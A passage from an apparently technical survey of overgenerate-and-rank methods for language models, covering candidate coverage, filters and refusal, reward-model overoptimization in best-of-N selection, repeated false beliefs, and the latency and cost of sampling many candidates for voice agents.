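In Ramirez and colleagues' ViGGO test, 37.2% of Jurassic-1's candidates were perfect before ranking. At that rate, the formula predicts that 99.0% of inputs will have at least one perfect candidate among ten, leaving three or four of the 360 inputs without one. After ranking, only 85.6% of the replies were perfect. The ranker always picks a candidate with the right act and no slot errors if there is one, so by its measure, all ten candidates had an error for about 52 inputs.

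The prediction fails because some inputs are harder than others. The 0.372 is an average, and a difficult input lowers the chances of all ten of its candidates. For a given average, coverage is highest when every input is equally difficult, so using the average in the formula always overestimates coverage. The table compares the prediction with the result for five of Ramirez and colleagues' systems.

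| System | Perfect candidates | Predicted coverage with ten | Perfect after ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurassic-1, televisions | 65.30% | over 99.9% | 98.85% |
| Jurassic-1, ViGGO | 37.2% | 99.0% | 85.6% |
| Jurassic-1, laptops | 36.35% | 98.9% | 80.95% |
| Fine-tuned on 100 examples per act, ViGGO | 40% | 99.4% | 78.61% |
| Fine-tuned on 5 examples per act, ViGGO | 9.10% | 61.5% | 38.88% |

The model fine-tuned on 100 examples per act wrote perfect replies slightly more often than the prompted Jurassic-1, but its coverage was seven points lower. For 19% of the inputs, it never produced the required act in ten attempts. A developer who compares generators only by average quality could easily choose the worse one for ranking.

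We can't tell from the published averages whether more than ten candidates would have helped. Two made-up cases illustrate this, both with an average success rate of 37.2% and coverage of about 85% with ten candidates.

| | Hard inputs | Other inputs | Coverage, N = 10 | Coverage, N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 14.5% of inputs, $p = 0$ | $p = 0.435$ | 85.2% | 85.5% |
| Case 2 | 24% of inputs, $p = 0.05$ | $p = 0.474$ | 85.5% | 98.2% |

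Extra candidates barely help in case 1, where the model cannot produce a perfect candidate for a seventh of the inputs, but they fix almost all the failures in case 2. Both cases are illustrations, not findings about Jurassic-1. A developer could tell them apart by counting the inputs with exactly one perfect candidate among the ten, which would be about 2% of inputs in case 1 and 9% in case 2.

### Filters, fallbacks and refusal

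A ranker outputs its top candidate even if every candidate is unacceptable. In *Generate, Filter, and Rank*, Challa, Upasani and colleagues (2019) measured how often this problem arises in weather reports. Four generators each wrote up to three responses per scenario, and crowdworkers judged the resulting 33,000 responses. For 12% of the scenarios, no response was grammatical. Common mistakes included repeated words and wrong articles, as in "an 61 percent chance".

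They added a filter, a small neural network that classifies responses as grammatical or ungrammatical, and set its threshold so that 98% of the responses it accepted were grammatical. A simple ranker then chose among the accepted responses by scoring how common their word sequences were.

| | Ungrammatical response chosen | Semantically incorrect response chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Ranker alone | 29.4% | 8.2% |
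| Filter, then ranker | 2.4% | 0.75% |

Even a perfect ranker would have chosen an ungrammatical response in the 12% of scenarios that had nothing better. In the other 17.4 points of the 29.4%, the ranker missed a grammatical response. The filter fixed both problems, while a better ranker could have fixed only the second. The fall in semantic errors was a side effect, since Challa and colleagues trained the filter only on grammar. They warn that a grammar filter alone does not ensure correct responses.

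The filter had to reject 27.2% of the grammatical responses to be this strict. It also leaves some scenarios with no candidates, probably at least one in ten given the figures above. The system needs a fallback for those. Challa and colleagues suggest a fixed template such as "Here's your weather forecast", which is dull but correct, shown above a card with the data.

The filter had to learn from the generators' own mistakes. When Challa and colleagues instead trained the same network on essays by people learning English, only 56.8% of the weather responses it accepted were grammatical. About 58% of all test responses were grammatical, so this filter was no better than accepting everything.

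An open question has no safe template, so the usual fallback is to decline to answer. GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter language model that Menick and colleagues at DeepMind described in 2022, combines ranking with refusal. It supports each answer with a quotation from a document. A reward model trained on human preferences scores the candidate answers, and the system declines if the best score is too low.

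People rated 80% of GopherCite's answers to a set of factual questions as high-quality when it answered all of them. The share rose to 90% when GopherCite declined to answer the lowest-scoring third of the questions. On questions that needed longer explanations, the share rose from 67% to 80%.

Per 100 factual questions, refusing prevents about 13 poor answers but loses 20 good ones. Per 100 questions asking for explanations, it prevents about 20 poor answers and loses 13 good ones. Whether refusing is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with no answer. Menick and colleagues also point out that a quotation can support a false claim.

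### Errors that pass the check

Any filter will accept some wrong candidates. Let $t$ be the share of correct candidates that it accepts and $f$ the share of wrong ones. Of all the candidates, a fraction $pt$ are correct and accepted, and a fraction $(1-p)f$ are wrong and accepted. The probability that an accepted answer is correct is therefore

$$\frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f}$$

The share of accepted answers that are correct depends on the generator as well as the filter. If half of 1,000 candidates are correct, a filter with $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$ accepts 450 correct ones and 50 wrong ones, so 90% of accepted answers are correct. If only 5% of the candidates are correct, the same filter accepts 45 correct ones and 95 wrong ones, so about 32% of accepted answers are correct.

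Sampling until the filter accepts something doesn't raise the 32%, because each new candidate has the same chances as the last. An answer accepted on the twentieth attempt is as likely to be wrong as one accepted on the first. Reducing $f$ to 0.01, however, raises the figure from 32% to 83%.

Challa and colleagues' filter had to reject far more responses from weak generators to keep the accepted ones reliable. At 98% precision, it accepted over 95% of the grammatical responses from each of their two best generators, which were right about 70% of the time. The other two generators were right only about 37% of the time, and to reach the same precision, the filter had to reject three quarters of one generator's grammatical responses and 90% of the other's. Some of this difference may be because the weaker generators made different kinds of mistakes.

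Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied this problem in computer code in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (first titled *Inference Scaling fLaws*). They had models write at least 200 programs for each task in HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. They used HumanEval's own tests as the filter, then a much larger set of hidden tests to check which accepted programs were correct. One accepted program was supposed to return the positive numbers from a list, but it also rounded decimals to whole numbers. It passed HumanEval's tests because they contained only whole numbers.

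Accepted programs were more often wrong when they came from weaker models. For some of these models, accepted programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's single attempts, so no amount of resampling would raise their accuracy to GPT-4o's level.

Stroebl and colleagues also found that the share of wrong programs among the accepted ones rose with the number of attempts. This is consistent with the argument that the twentieth attempt at a single task is no worse than the first, because tasks differ in difficulty. The system solves the easy ones within a few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, on which wrong programs outnumber right ones.

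Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on half of its tasks and 1% of the time on the other half. A filter accepts every correct answer and 10% of wrong ones. The system generates up to $K$ answers per task, stopping when the filter accepts one.

| Maximum attempts, $K$ | Right answers shown | Wrong answers shown | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.5% | 6.0% | 34.5 |
| 2 | 48.1% | 10.5% | 37.6 |
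| 5 | 50.8% | 21.1% | 29.7 |
| 20 | 52.9% | 42.1% | 10.8 |

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the best limit here is two attempts. Stroebl and colleagues ran the same kind of calculation on real programs. When they assumed that a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they describe. If errors do enough harm, it is best not to try at all. These limits ignore the cost of computing, and including it would lower them further.

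The experiments used code and models from 2024, but the formula applies to any filter that sometimes accepts errors. The slot rules for video games are such a filter, because they can't detect an invented award for a soundtrack.

*Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) proposes judging each candidate several times. Repeating the task makes it likely that at least one candidate is correct, and a majority vote among judges limits the chance of selecting a hallucination. If one judge is right 80% of the time about both correct and wrong candidates, a majority of five independent judges is right 94% of the time. When 5% of candidates are correct, the share of accepted answers that are correct rises from 17% with one judge to 46% with five.

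The paper derives explicit limits on the risk of selecting a hallucination, but these limits assume that errors are independent. Five runs of the same model may all miss the same mistake, and then the extra runs don't help. The guarantee that a correct answer exists among the candidates also requires knowing $p$ for the specific task. The ViGGO results show that an average over many tasks is not a substitute.

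A developer can get a simpler guarantee by testing the whole system. If people check 300 randomly chosen accepted answers and find no errors, the true error rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. This guarantee requires no assumptions about the judges, but it holds only while users' questions resemble the tested ones.

### Selecting too hard

Unlike a filter with a fixed threshold, a ranker that compares scores in effect becomes stricter as the number of candidates grows, because the winning score rises. This improves the output as long as higher scores mean better answers, which may not be true at the very top of the scale.

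Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat this as statistical error. A candidate's score is its true quality plus the reward model's error, so picking the highest score favours candidates the model overrates. A ranker can be accurate on average and still be badly wrong about the candidates it selects. Known results include answers that score well but that people dislike because they are repetitive, too long or exaggerated in style.

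Ordinary random error in the ranker is fairly harmless. Suppose quality and the ranker's errors are independent and normally distributed with the same standard deviation. The top-scoring of ten candidates then scores, on average, 2.18 standard deviations above the mean, and half of that is real quality. With a larger N, half of the gain in score is still error, but average quality doesn't fall. Quality falls only if the ranker overrates some outputs so much that they displace good ones among the highest scores.

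Selection can make such outputs more common by a factor of at most N. To see why, let $u$ be the share of the model's possible outputs that score below a particular one. That output wins if the other N − 1 candidates all score lower, which has probability $u^{N-1}$. Any of the N candidates could be the winner, so selection multiplies the output's probability by $N u^{N-1}$. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the winning outputs gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

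$$\int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \log\left(N u^{N-1}\right) du = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives this as an upper bound. Ties between candidates make the true value lower, and if all outputs have the same score, selection changes nothing. The bound is 1.4 for ten candidates, 3.6 for 100 and 5.9 for 1,000, so the selected outputs move away from the original model slowly as candidates are added. But rare flaws can still become common. If the model produces a flawed output once in 1,000 attempts, and the ranker wrongly scores it above everything else, the user will see it 1% of the time with ten candidates, 10% with 100 and 63% with 1,000.

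Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the damage. Human ratings of so many outputs would have been too expensive, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for people, and smaller proxy models learned from its preferences. The researchers then selected outputs by the proxy score and tracked the gold score. For best-of-N, the results fit a simple curve,

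$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $R$ is the gain in the gold score, $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The gain rises until $d = \alpha / 2\beta$ and then falls, even though the proxy score keeps rising.

The best N depends heavily on the ranker's flaws. With $\alpha = 1$ for illustration, the best N is about 150 when $\beta = 0.25$ but only about 12 when $\beta = 0.4$. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, which trains the generator to get higher scores, takes more divergence than best-of-N to improve the output and also to make it worse.

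A newer law includes the amount of training data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. If the proxy learned from $M$ comparisons and the allowed divergence is $K$, performance grows roughly in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$$

This matched the results well, both for best-of-N and for another method that favours high scores. Once the divergence exceeds the limit set by the data, adding candidates stops helping, and only more comparisons will raise the limit. Unlike the 2022 curve, this one levels off and never falls, so it may overestimate performance at very large N.

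*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that a large N can do real harm in the worst case. If the ranker's average squared error is $\varepsilon^2$, there are problems for which best-of-N falls short of the best achievable result by at least

$$0.95\,\varepsilon\,\sqrt{N/32}$$

This is because rare outputs contribute little to the ranker's average error. An output with probability $3/N$ can have an error as large as $\varepsilon\sqrt{N/3}$ without pushing the average squared error above $\varepsilon^2$, and there is a 95% chance that at least one of N candidates is that output. A hundred times as many candidates therefore makes the worst-case loss ten times as large. Real rankers may do much better, since the proof assumes the error falls on the worst possible output.

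Researchers have proposed several corrections:

- **Ensembles.** The system averages the scores of several reward models, so that no single model's quirks decide the outcome. Like a panel of judges, this works only if their mistakes differ.
- **Pessimistic scores.** The system subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. With a penalty equal to the uncertainty, a candidate with a score of 8 ± 3 counts as 5 and loses to one with 7 ± 0.5, which counts as 6.5.
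- **Soft best-of-N.** Instead of always taking the top candidate, the system draws one at random, with higher scores more likely. Between scores of 2 and 1, for example, it might pick the higher one 73% of the time.
- **Regularized selection.** *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* limits how far selection can move away from the original model, using a measure that is more sensitive to rare outputs than KL divergence.
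- **Best-of-Poisson.** The number of candidates is itself random, which gives finer control over how strongly the system selects.

For hallucination, over-optimization is probably a smaller worry than the other failures in this section, because most of the systems described so far use between five and 40 candidates. But a poor ranker can do harm even in that range. When Gemma ranked 32 translations by listing their errors, the chosen translations were worse than those of a system without ranking.

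### False beliefs that every sample repeats

Sampling exposes an error only if the model sometimes avoids it. *The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A et al., 2026) describes a model that answered "baseball" all three times it was asked which sport Masahito Noto plays, when the correct answer is football. A ranker cannot correct this error because none of the candidates is right, and a ranker based on agreement would rate "baseball" as certain.

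Darshan and colleagues asked four small models questions from three factual datasets, three times each. When all three answers to a question were wrong, they counted how often at least two matched. The ranges in the table cover the three datasets.

| Model | Questions with three wrong answers | Share of these with a repeated wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29–71% | 63–67% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37–63% | 59–77% |
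| LLaDA 8B | 50–72% | 65–77% |
| Dream 7B | 50–76% | 16–30% |

On the easiest dataset for Llama, about 19% of all questions had a repeated wrong answer. However, two matches out of three samples is a loose standard, and more samples might have produced a right answer to some of these questions. Dream's figures are low, but its method of generating text by filling in masked words over many steps can't explain this, because LLaDA does the same.

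*Too Consistent to Detect* uses a stricter definition, in which the greedy output and 15 samples all give the same wrong answer. It tests how well different methods separate these errors from correct answers, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy scored between 0.36 and 0.54 on these errors, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples. It can score below 0.5 because the repeated errors have zero entropy by definition, while some correct answers vary a little. Asking the model whether its answer is true worked somewhat better, scoring 0.53 to 0.75.

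Taking candidates from different models may help, depending on whether the models make the same errors. The evidence on this is mixed. Among questions to which Qwen2.5 14B consistently gave the same wrong answer, Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated that error on only 9.6%. But Llama is much larger, so the overlap may be low because it answered more of the questions correctly.

Darshan and colleagues compared LLaDA and Dream on 347 questions that both got wrong. LLaDA repeated a wrong answer on 248 of these, and Dream's answers varied on 181 of those 248. A system could use this variation as a warning sign, but ranking the candidates wouldn't find the right answer, because neither model produced it.

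Other studies found much more overlap. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) examined Rust code that refers to things that don't exist. It found that 55% of the fictitious modules came from more than one model, but only 25% of the other fictitious items did. The paper suggests that gaps in the training data cause the shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on multiple-choice questions and found that two models often chose the same answer even when both were wrong. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models. Combining the best available models may therefore add less variety than a developer would hope.

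Models can also differ widely in quality. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 recent models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. Accuracy ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest. When models differ this much, a vote that counts them all equally could do worse than the strongest model alone.

Coverage means little when a question has few possible answers, because some of the correct candidates are lucky guesses. Fifteen random guesses among four options would include the correct answer 98.7% of the time, so high coverage on such questions would not show that a ranker could do better.

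A second model may be more useful as a judge than as a source of candidates. *Too Consistent to Detect* trained probes on models' internal activity to recognize wrong answers. For Qwen2.5 7B's repeated errors on science questions, a probe on the model itself scored 0.83. Adding a probe on Llama 3.1 70B raised this to 0.88, and even a Llama model with three billion parameters raised it to 0.85. The second model processes the answer only once and generates no text. Judges from a different model family worked better than judges of the same size from the same family.

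Retrieved evidence, such as the search results that helped GPT-5 mini, goes further because it can correct an error that every model makes. It also lets the ranker compare each candidate with a source. Manrique and colleagues recommend retrieval for Colombian law, although they didn't test it. They also cite a study of commercial US legal research tools, which retrieve documents before answering but still gave incorrect answers 17% to 33% of the time.

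## Where the time goes

More candidates, extra judges and searches for evidence all add work before the system can answer. The added wait depends on how much of that work the hardware can do in parallel.

### The parts of the wait

On a busy server, a request first waits in a queue. The model then reads the prompt, a stage called prefill. As *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture in LLM Serving Engines* (2026) explains, prefill handles all the prompt's tokens in parallel and produces the first output token. Decoding produces the rest of the output, one token per step. The ranker then scores the finished candidates, and the system displays the winner or turns it into speech.

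The time to first token includes both queueing and prefill, according to *Crossflow* (2026). For long prompts, prefill takes up most of that time (*PrefixBench-H100*, 2026).

Let $Q$ be the time in the queue, $P$ the time to read the prompt, $L_i$ the number of tokens in candidate $i$, $d$ the time per token, $R$ the time to score all N candidates, and $A$ the time for delivery. If the model writes the candidates one after another, the user waits

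$$T_{\text{sequential}} = Q + P + d \sum_{i=1}^{N} L_i + R + A$$

If it writes them in parallel, the user waits

$$T_{\text{parallel}} = Q + P + d_N \max_i L_i + R + A$$

where $d_N$ is the time per step when N candidates share the hardware. Only the longest candidate now matters, instead of the sum of all of them. The first formula assumes that the server keeps the processed prompt between candidates. Otherwise $P$ counts N times.

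The scoring time $R$ depends on the kind of ranker. A reward model or an entailment model only reads each candidate, which takes as long as reading a prompt of the same length. A judge that reasons before giving its verdict also has to generate tokens. Dinne, Alluri and Maiti (2026), in *Real-Time Hallucination Correction at Zero Latency Cost*, describe voice agents made by the company Giga, where a reasoning model takes about three seconds to check a reply for hallucinations. They estimate that checking every reply before speaking it would add three to four seconds to each turn, including the 96% or so of turns that contain no hallucination.

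### Why ten candidates don't take ten times as long

Decoding is slow mainly because the chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory for every token. Its arithmetic units spend most of each step idle. When several candidates run together as a batch, the chip fetches the weights once per step and uses them for every candidate. The length of a step is roughly the longer of two times, one for moving data and one for arithmetic:

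$$d_N \approx \max\left(\frac{W + C_N}{B},\; \frac{N f}{F}\right)$$

$W$ is the size of the weights, $C_N$ is the size of the stored results for the text so far, and $B$ is the amount of data the memory can deliver per second. Each token takes $f$ operations, and the chip can perform $F$ operations per second.

A model with 8 billion parameters of two bytes each has 16 GB of weights. On a chip that can move 2,000 GB and perform 300 trillion operations per second, fetching those weights takes 8 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token, at about two operations per parameter, takes 0.05 milliseconds. Generating one token for each of ten candidates needs about half a millisecond of arithmetic, so the step still takes 8 milliseconds. Arithmetic becomes the bottleneck only at about 150 candidates. Real chips fall short of both peak rates, so these figures are rough.

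In two studies, generating several outputs at once added little delay. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, ran a 32-billion-parameter model that generated a single output at 22.7 tokens per second, or one token every 44 milliseconds. Generating 16 outputs added almost no delay, and 64 added a little. In *SimpleTool* (2026), generating eight outputs in parallel from the same prompt kept 93% of the single-output speed per token on average, so each step took about 8% longer.

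The candidates also share a prompt, so the server needs to process and store it only once. vLLM, a program for running language models on servers, can do this automatically. It divides each prompt into blocks (16 tokens each by default) and reuses any block it has already processed.

Long outputs reduce the saving because the candidates share only the prompt. The model stores intermediate results for every token, known as the KV cache, and rereads them at each step. If the cache takes up 0.13 MB per token in the example above, ten 60-token replies eventually add only 0.08 GB to the 16 GB of weights. Ten 10,000-token answers add 13 GB, so the last step moves almost twice as much data as the first. *SLIM* (2026) explains that the caches also fill the chip's memory, which limits how many outputs can run at once.

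A busy server may have little idle arithmetic capacity, because it already batches requests from different users. If 150 other requests are running on the example chip, asking for ten candidates instead of one lengthens every step by about 6% for all users. A long new prompt can also slow every request in the batch, because they all share each step. *Simulate Before You Scale* (2026) describes how a server that runs out of cache memory suspends some requests and later has to recompute or reload their stored results. If the server suspends one of ten candidates, the whole reply is late, because the ranker needs all ten.

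### Delay, computing cost and capacity

A method can be faster for the user and still use far more computation. On a set of competition mathematics problems, Wang, Zhang and colleagues compared a vote over parallel answers with a single long chain of reasoning. The vote reached the same accuracy 1.6 times as fast but generated about nine times as many tokens.

Generating several candidates per question also reduces the number of people a server can handle at once. A server with room for 100 outputs at a time can serve 100 people if each question gets one output, but only ten if each gets ten. An eleventh person's question has to wait in the queue. $Q$ can therefore grow even when generation is hardly slower, and a developer who tests the system on an idle machine won't notice the increase.

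Huang, Damani and colleagues (2025) write in *Latency and Token-Aware Test-Time Compute* that the latency of best-of-N grows only modestly with N. They timed one question at a time, with a whole chip available for its candidates, which limits what we can conclude from their result.

### A worked example: ten candidates on a phone call

Two delays remain however much hardware is available. The ranker has to wait for the slowest candidate, and the system can't stream its reply.

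As an illustration, suppose a voice agent on an idle server takes 200 milliseconds to read the prompt, then writes a 60-token reply at 20 milliseconds per token. The speech synthesizer can start once it has five tokens, and it takes 100 milliseconds to produce the first sound. Speaking the whole reply takes 16 seconds. If the agent instead generates ten 60-token candidates in parallel, each step takes 22 milliseconds, and ranking the candidates takes 150 milliseconds.

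| | One attempt, streamed | Ten in parallel, ranked | Ten one after another, ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caller hears the first word | 0.40 s | 1.77 s | 12.45 s |
| Final text is ready | 1.40 s | 1.67 s | 12.35 s |
| Caller hears the last word | 16.4 s | 17.8 s | 28.5 s |
| Tokens generated | 60 | 600 | 600 |

The parallel system finishes only 0.27 seconds later than the single attempt, but the silence before the first word is more than four times as long. Of the extra 1.37 seconds of silence, 1.10 comes from waiting for the other 55 tokens, 0.15 from the ranker and 0.12 from the slower steps. A ranker that took no time would therefore shorten the silence by only 0.15 seconds.

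In practice the candidates would differ in length. If their lengths are normally distributed with a mean of 60 tokens and a standard deviation of 12, the longest of ten will average about 78 tokens. The first word then comes after 2.17 seconds, even if the ranker chooses a much shorter reply.

With a faster generator and a slower judge, judging takes most of the time. Dinne and colleagues plan for 600 milliseconds to the first token and 75 tokens per second after that, so a 40-token reply is complete after about 1.1 seconds. Waiting for the full text adds only about half a second, whereas their three-second check would bring the total to over four seconds.

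Whether ranking is worthwhile can depend on which delay a developer counts. Huang and colleagues score each method by its accuracy $a$ minus penalties for the tokens it generates, $T$, and its latency, $L$:

$$U = a - \lambda_T T - \lambda_L L$$

Suppose ranking raises the share of accurate replies from 80% to 88%, and the developer would give up five percentage points of accuracy to save a second and one point to save 100 tokens. If $L$ is the time until the final text is ready, ten parallel candidates score 73.7 and a single attempt scores 72.4. If $L$ is the time to the first word, the ten candidates score 73.2 and the single attempt scores 77.4. Huang and colleagues use the total time for generation and scoring. That measure suits their mathematics problems, but on a phone call it would not show the loss of streaming.

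### How quickly a spoken reply has to come

People leave very short gaps when they talk to each other. In *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation*, Stivers and colleagues (2009) studied ten languages, from those of traditional indigenous communities to major world languages. Speakers of all ten tended to avoid both talking over each other and leaving silences. The average gap between a yes/no question and the response in that study was 208 milliseconds, ranging from about 7 for Japanese speakers to 469 for Danish speakers, according to *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*. *Human turn-taking development* reports that a later study of 24 languages found an average of 59 milliseconds between turns.

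Longer gaps also carry meaning. Levinson and Torreira (2015), in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*, report that gaps of over 300 milliseconds make a plain acceptance less likely, and that gaps of 700 milliseconds or more are associated with unwelcome answers. In one phone call they quote, a caller asks whether someone will be in the office on Monday, hears nothing for two seconds, and answers himself: "Probably not." The 1.77-second delay in the worked example is nearly as long.

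These studies are about people talking to people, and callers may be more patient with a machine. Companies that build voice agents seem to allow more time. Dinne and colleagues give a limit of roughly one second before the conversation "feels broken", but Replicant warns in *Balancing the tradeoffs of supervisor LLMs in real-time conversations* that even a few hundred milliseconds of delay can disrupt a call.

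Many current systems meet the one-second limit, but some well-known ones don't. The table shows a selection from Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* in early December 2026. Artificial Analysis measures the time to first audio on Big Bench Audio, a set of spoken reasoning questions, and the last column shows the share of those questions that each system answered correctly.

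| System | Time to first audio | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Live (High) | 0.39 s | 98.3% |
| Phonic 1.1 (High) | 0.80 s | 99.5% |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 0.81 s | 98.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live (Minimal) | 0.96 s | 71.3% |
| GPT Realtime (August 2025) | 0.98 s | 83.3% |
| GPT-Live-1 (Astra, medium) | 1.34 s | 90.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live (High) | 2.99 s | 96.6% |
| StepAudio 3 Realtime | 8.83 s | 99.7% |

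Gemini 3.1 Flash Live got many more answers right on the higher of its two reasoning settings, but took three times as long to start speaking. Gemini 4 Live's result suggests that reasoning models are now fast enough to speak live on a call, at least for questions like these. Dinne and colleagues had written in May 2026 that they were too slow.

Overgenerate-and-rank would still use up most of the time these systems have gained. Adding the 1.37 seconds from the worked example to Gemini 4 Live's response time would delay its first audio to 1.76 seconds, over the one-second limit.

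The first audio isn't always the start of the answer. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) describes GPT-Realtime-2, a voice model that can begin with a short phrase such as "let me check that" while it works on the request. This fills the silence but doesn't make the answer arrive sooner. The model's default reasoning effort is low, which favours speed on simple requests.

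### Uses that can wait

Even a phone call has moments when a delay is acceptable. Replicant may ask a caller to hold briefly while it verifies their identity, or while it reviews the whole conversation for hallucinations at the end of the call. It runs its slowest checks after the caller has hung up. These can't prevent an error, but they allow the company to tell its client about it and adjust the agent.

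Someone who asks for a report, a proof or a piece of code can usually wait much longer. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the most accurate settings took about 40 seconds per mathematics problem. Several companies now sell slower modes that use more computation per answer, though the companies reveal little about how these modes select their output.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* describes a pro mode that applies "more model work" to a request and then returns a single answer. OpenAI recommends pro mode for complex optimization, high-value coding and deep analysis, and the standard mode for routine or latency-sensitive work. The guide doesn't explain the extra work further, except to say that developers needn't ask for several candidate answers. OpenAI had earlier said that the pro version of GPT-5 used parallel computation. OpenAI's *o3-pro*, which covers an older model, says that some requests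 may take several minutes and suggests running them in the background.

Deep Think, a mode of Google's Gemini models, generates and considers many ideas at once, sometimes revising or combining them, according to the Google announcement that Simon Willison quotes in *Deep Think in the Gemini app*. It therefore does more than rank candidates, since its final answer may differ from all of them. At its release in 2025, only subscribers paying $250 a month could use it. A related version that reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad took hours per problem, so Google released a faster one that reached the bronze-medal standard.

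Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* presents the February 2026 version of Deep Think as a tool for science, research and engineering. That version scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. But it ran on the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from parallel thinking. xAI sells a similar system for research tasks. Cloudflare's *Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent* describes it as several agents collaborating in parallel.

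These modes can be expensive because the customer pays for work that never appears in the answer. OpenAI charges the model's standard rates for all the tokens that pro mode uses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists those rates as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens.

A developer can also sample and rank without a special mode. With a 5,000-token prompt and a 2,000-token report, one attempt costs $0.15 at these rates and ten cost $1.50. Storing the prompt for reuse lowers the cost of ten to about $1.11, if the first request has stored it before the others arrive. The ranker costs extra, and so do the model's hidden reasoning tokens. OpenAI charges for these as output, and a single request can use tens of thousands of them. OpenAI halves its prices for its Batch and Flex services and doubles them for Fast mode. If nobody is waiting for the report, the developer could generate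 ten candidates through Batch for $0.75, five times the price of one standard attempt.

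## Making selection faster at run time

Generating ten full candidates wastes computation if the first four already agree or if some are clearly poor after a few words. Developers can avoid this waste in several ways, but many of them don't shorten the wait, which matters more on a phone call.

### Stopping once the answers agree

Majority voting normally uses a fixed number of samples. In *Let's Sample Step by Step*, Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues (2023) decide after each sample whether to draw another. Their method, Adaptive-Consistency, compares the votes for the two leading answers, $v_1$ and $v_2$. Let $\theta$ be the leader's share of those two answers' votes if sampling went on forever. If every value of $\theta$ is equally likely beforehand, the probability that the leader really is ahead is

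$$P(\theta > 0.5) = \frac{\int_{0.5}^{1} \theta^{v_1}(1-\theta)^{v_2}\, d\theta}{\int_{0}^{1} \theta^{v_1}(1-\theta)^{v_2}\, d\theta}$$

Sampling stops when this probability exceeds 95%. Four identical answers are enough, giving 97%. The leader needs six votes if a rival has one, and eight if the rival has two. In the library example, 1911 led by three votes to one, which gives only 81%, so the program would sample again.

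The table compares this rule with a fixed number of samples, which was 40 for everything except code.

| Task | Accuracy, fixed | Accuracy, adaptive | Samples, fixed | Samples, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 73.2% | 73.1% | 40 | 13.8 |
| Common sense | 66.0% | 65.8% | 40 | 15.8 |
| Symbolic reasoning | 72.8% | 72.8% | 40 | 13.1 |
| Code | 35.2% | 35.6% | 312.5 | 173.6 |

The saving depends on how consistent the model is. GPT-3.5 Turbo needed 10 samples on average and the weaker Vicuna-13B needed 21.7.

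The rule checks only whether the leading answer is stable, so sampling can stop on a wrong answer. In the Volvo example, Gemma 2 9B would answer "BMW" four times in a row about a third of the time, and sampling would then stop. Stopping early would do little harm here, because "BMW" would almost certainly also win the vote with 40 samples.

Adaptive-Consistency can be slower than parallel sampling because it draws its samples one at a time. On the phone call in the previous section, writing four replies in succession would take 4.8 seconds, whereas writing ten in parallel takes 1.3 seconds. *MARS* (2026) makes the same objection to most of the method's successors. Early-Stopping Self-Consistency, which *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking* (2026) describes, is a compromise that samples a small group of replies in parallel and stops if they all agree.

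MARS starts every candidate at once, checks their provisional answers at intervals, and stops them before they finish. *Funnel of Thoughts* (2026) also combines early votes with pruning. Both reduce the wait as well as the computation, but they suit problems with a short final answer, because they count provisional answers and a half-written video game recommendation has none.

Other successors use extra evidence to stop sooner:

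- ReASC accepts the first answer immediately if the model's confidence in it is high enough, as *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (2026) explains. Otherwise it keeps sampling and gives confident answers more weight.
- *CGES* (2025) also weighs answers by confidence, so a correct answer with few votes can beat a common one that the model is unsure of.
- *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) alternates between solving a problem in words and solving it with a program, and can stop when the two agree. A mistake is presumably less likely to recur in a different format.

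The first two would do badly on false beliefs that the model holds confidently, since they would stop early and output them.

### Trying again only after a warning

Guerreiro and colleagues generated extra translations only when the model's confidence in the first was low. If a detector flags 10% of first attempts and each flag leads to ten more candidates, the system generates an average of two candidates per input instead of eleven.

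On the phone call, this would reduce computation but barely shorten the silence, because the system must finish and check the first reply before speaking. With a detector that takes 80 milliseconds, the caller would hear the first word after 1.58 seconds if the reply passes and after 3.05 seconds if it doesn't. The average is 1.73 seconds, compared with 1.77 seconds for ranking ten candidates every time.

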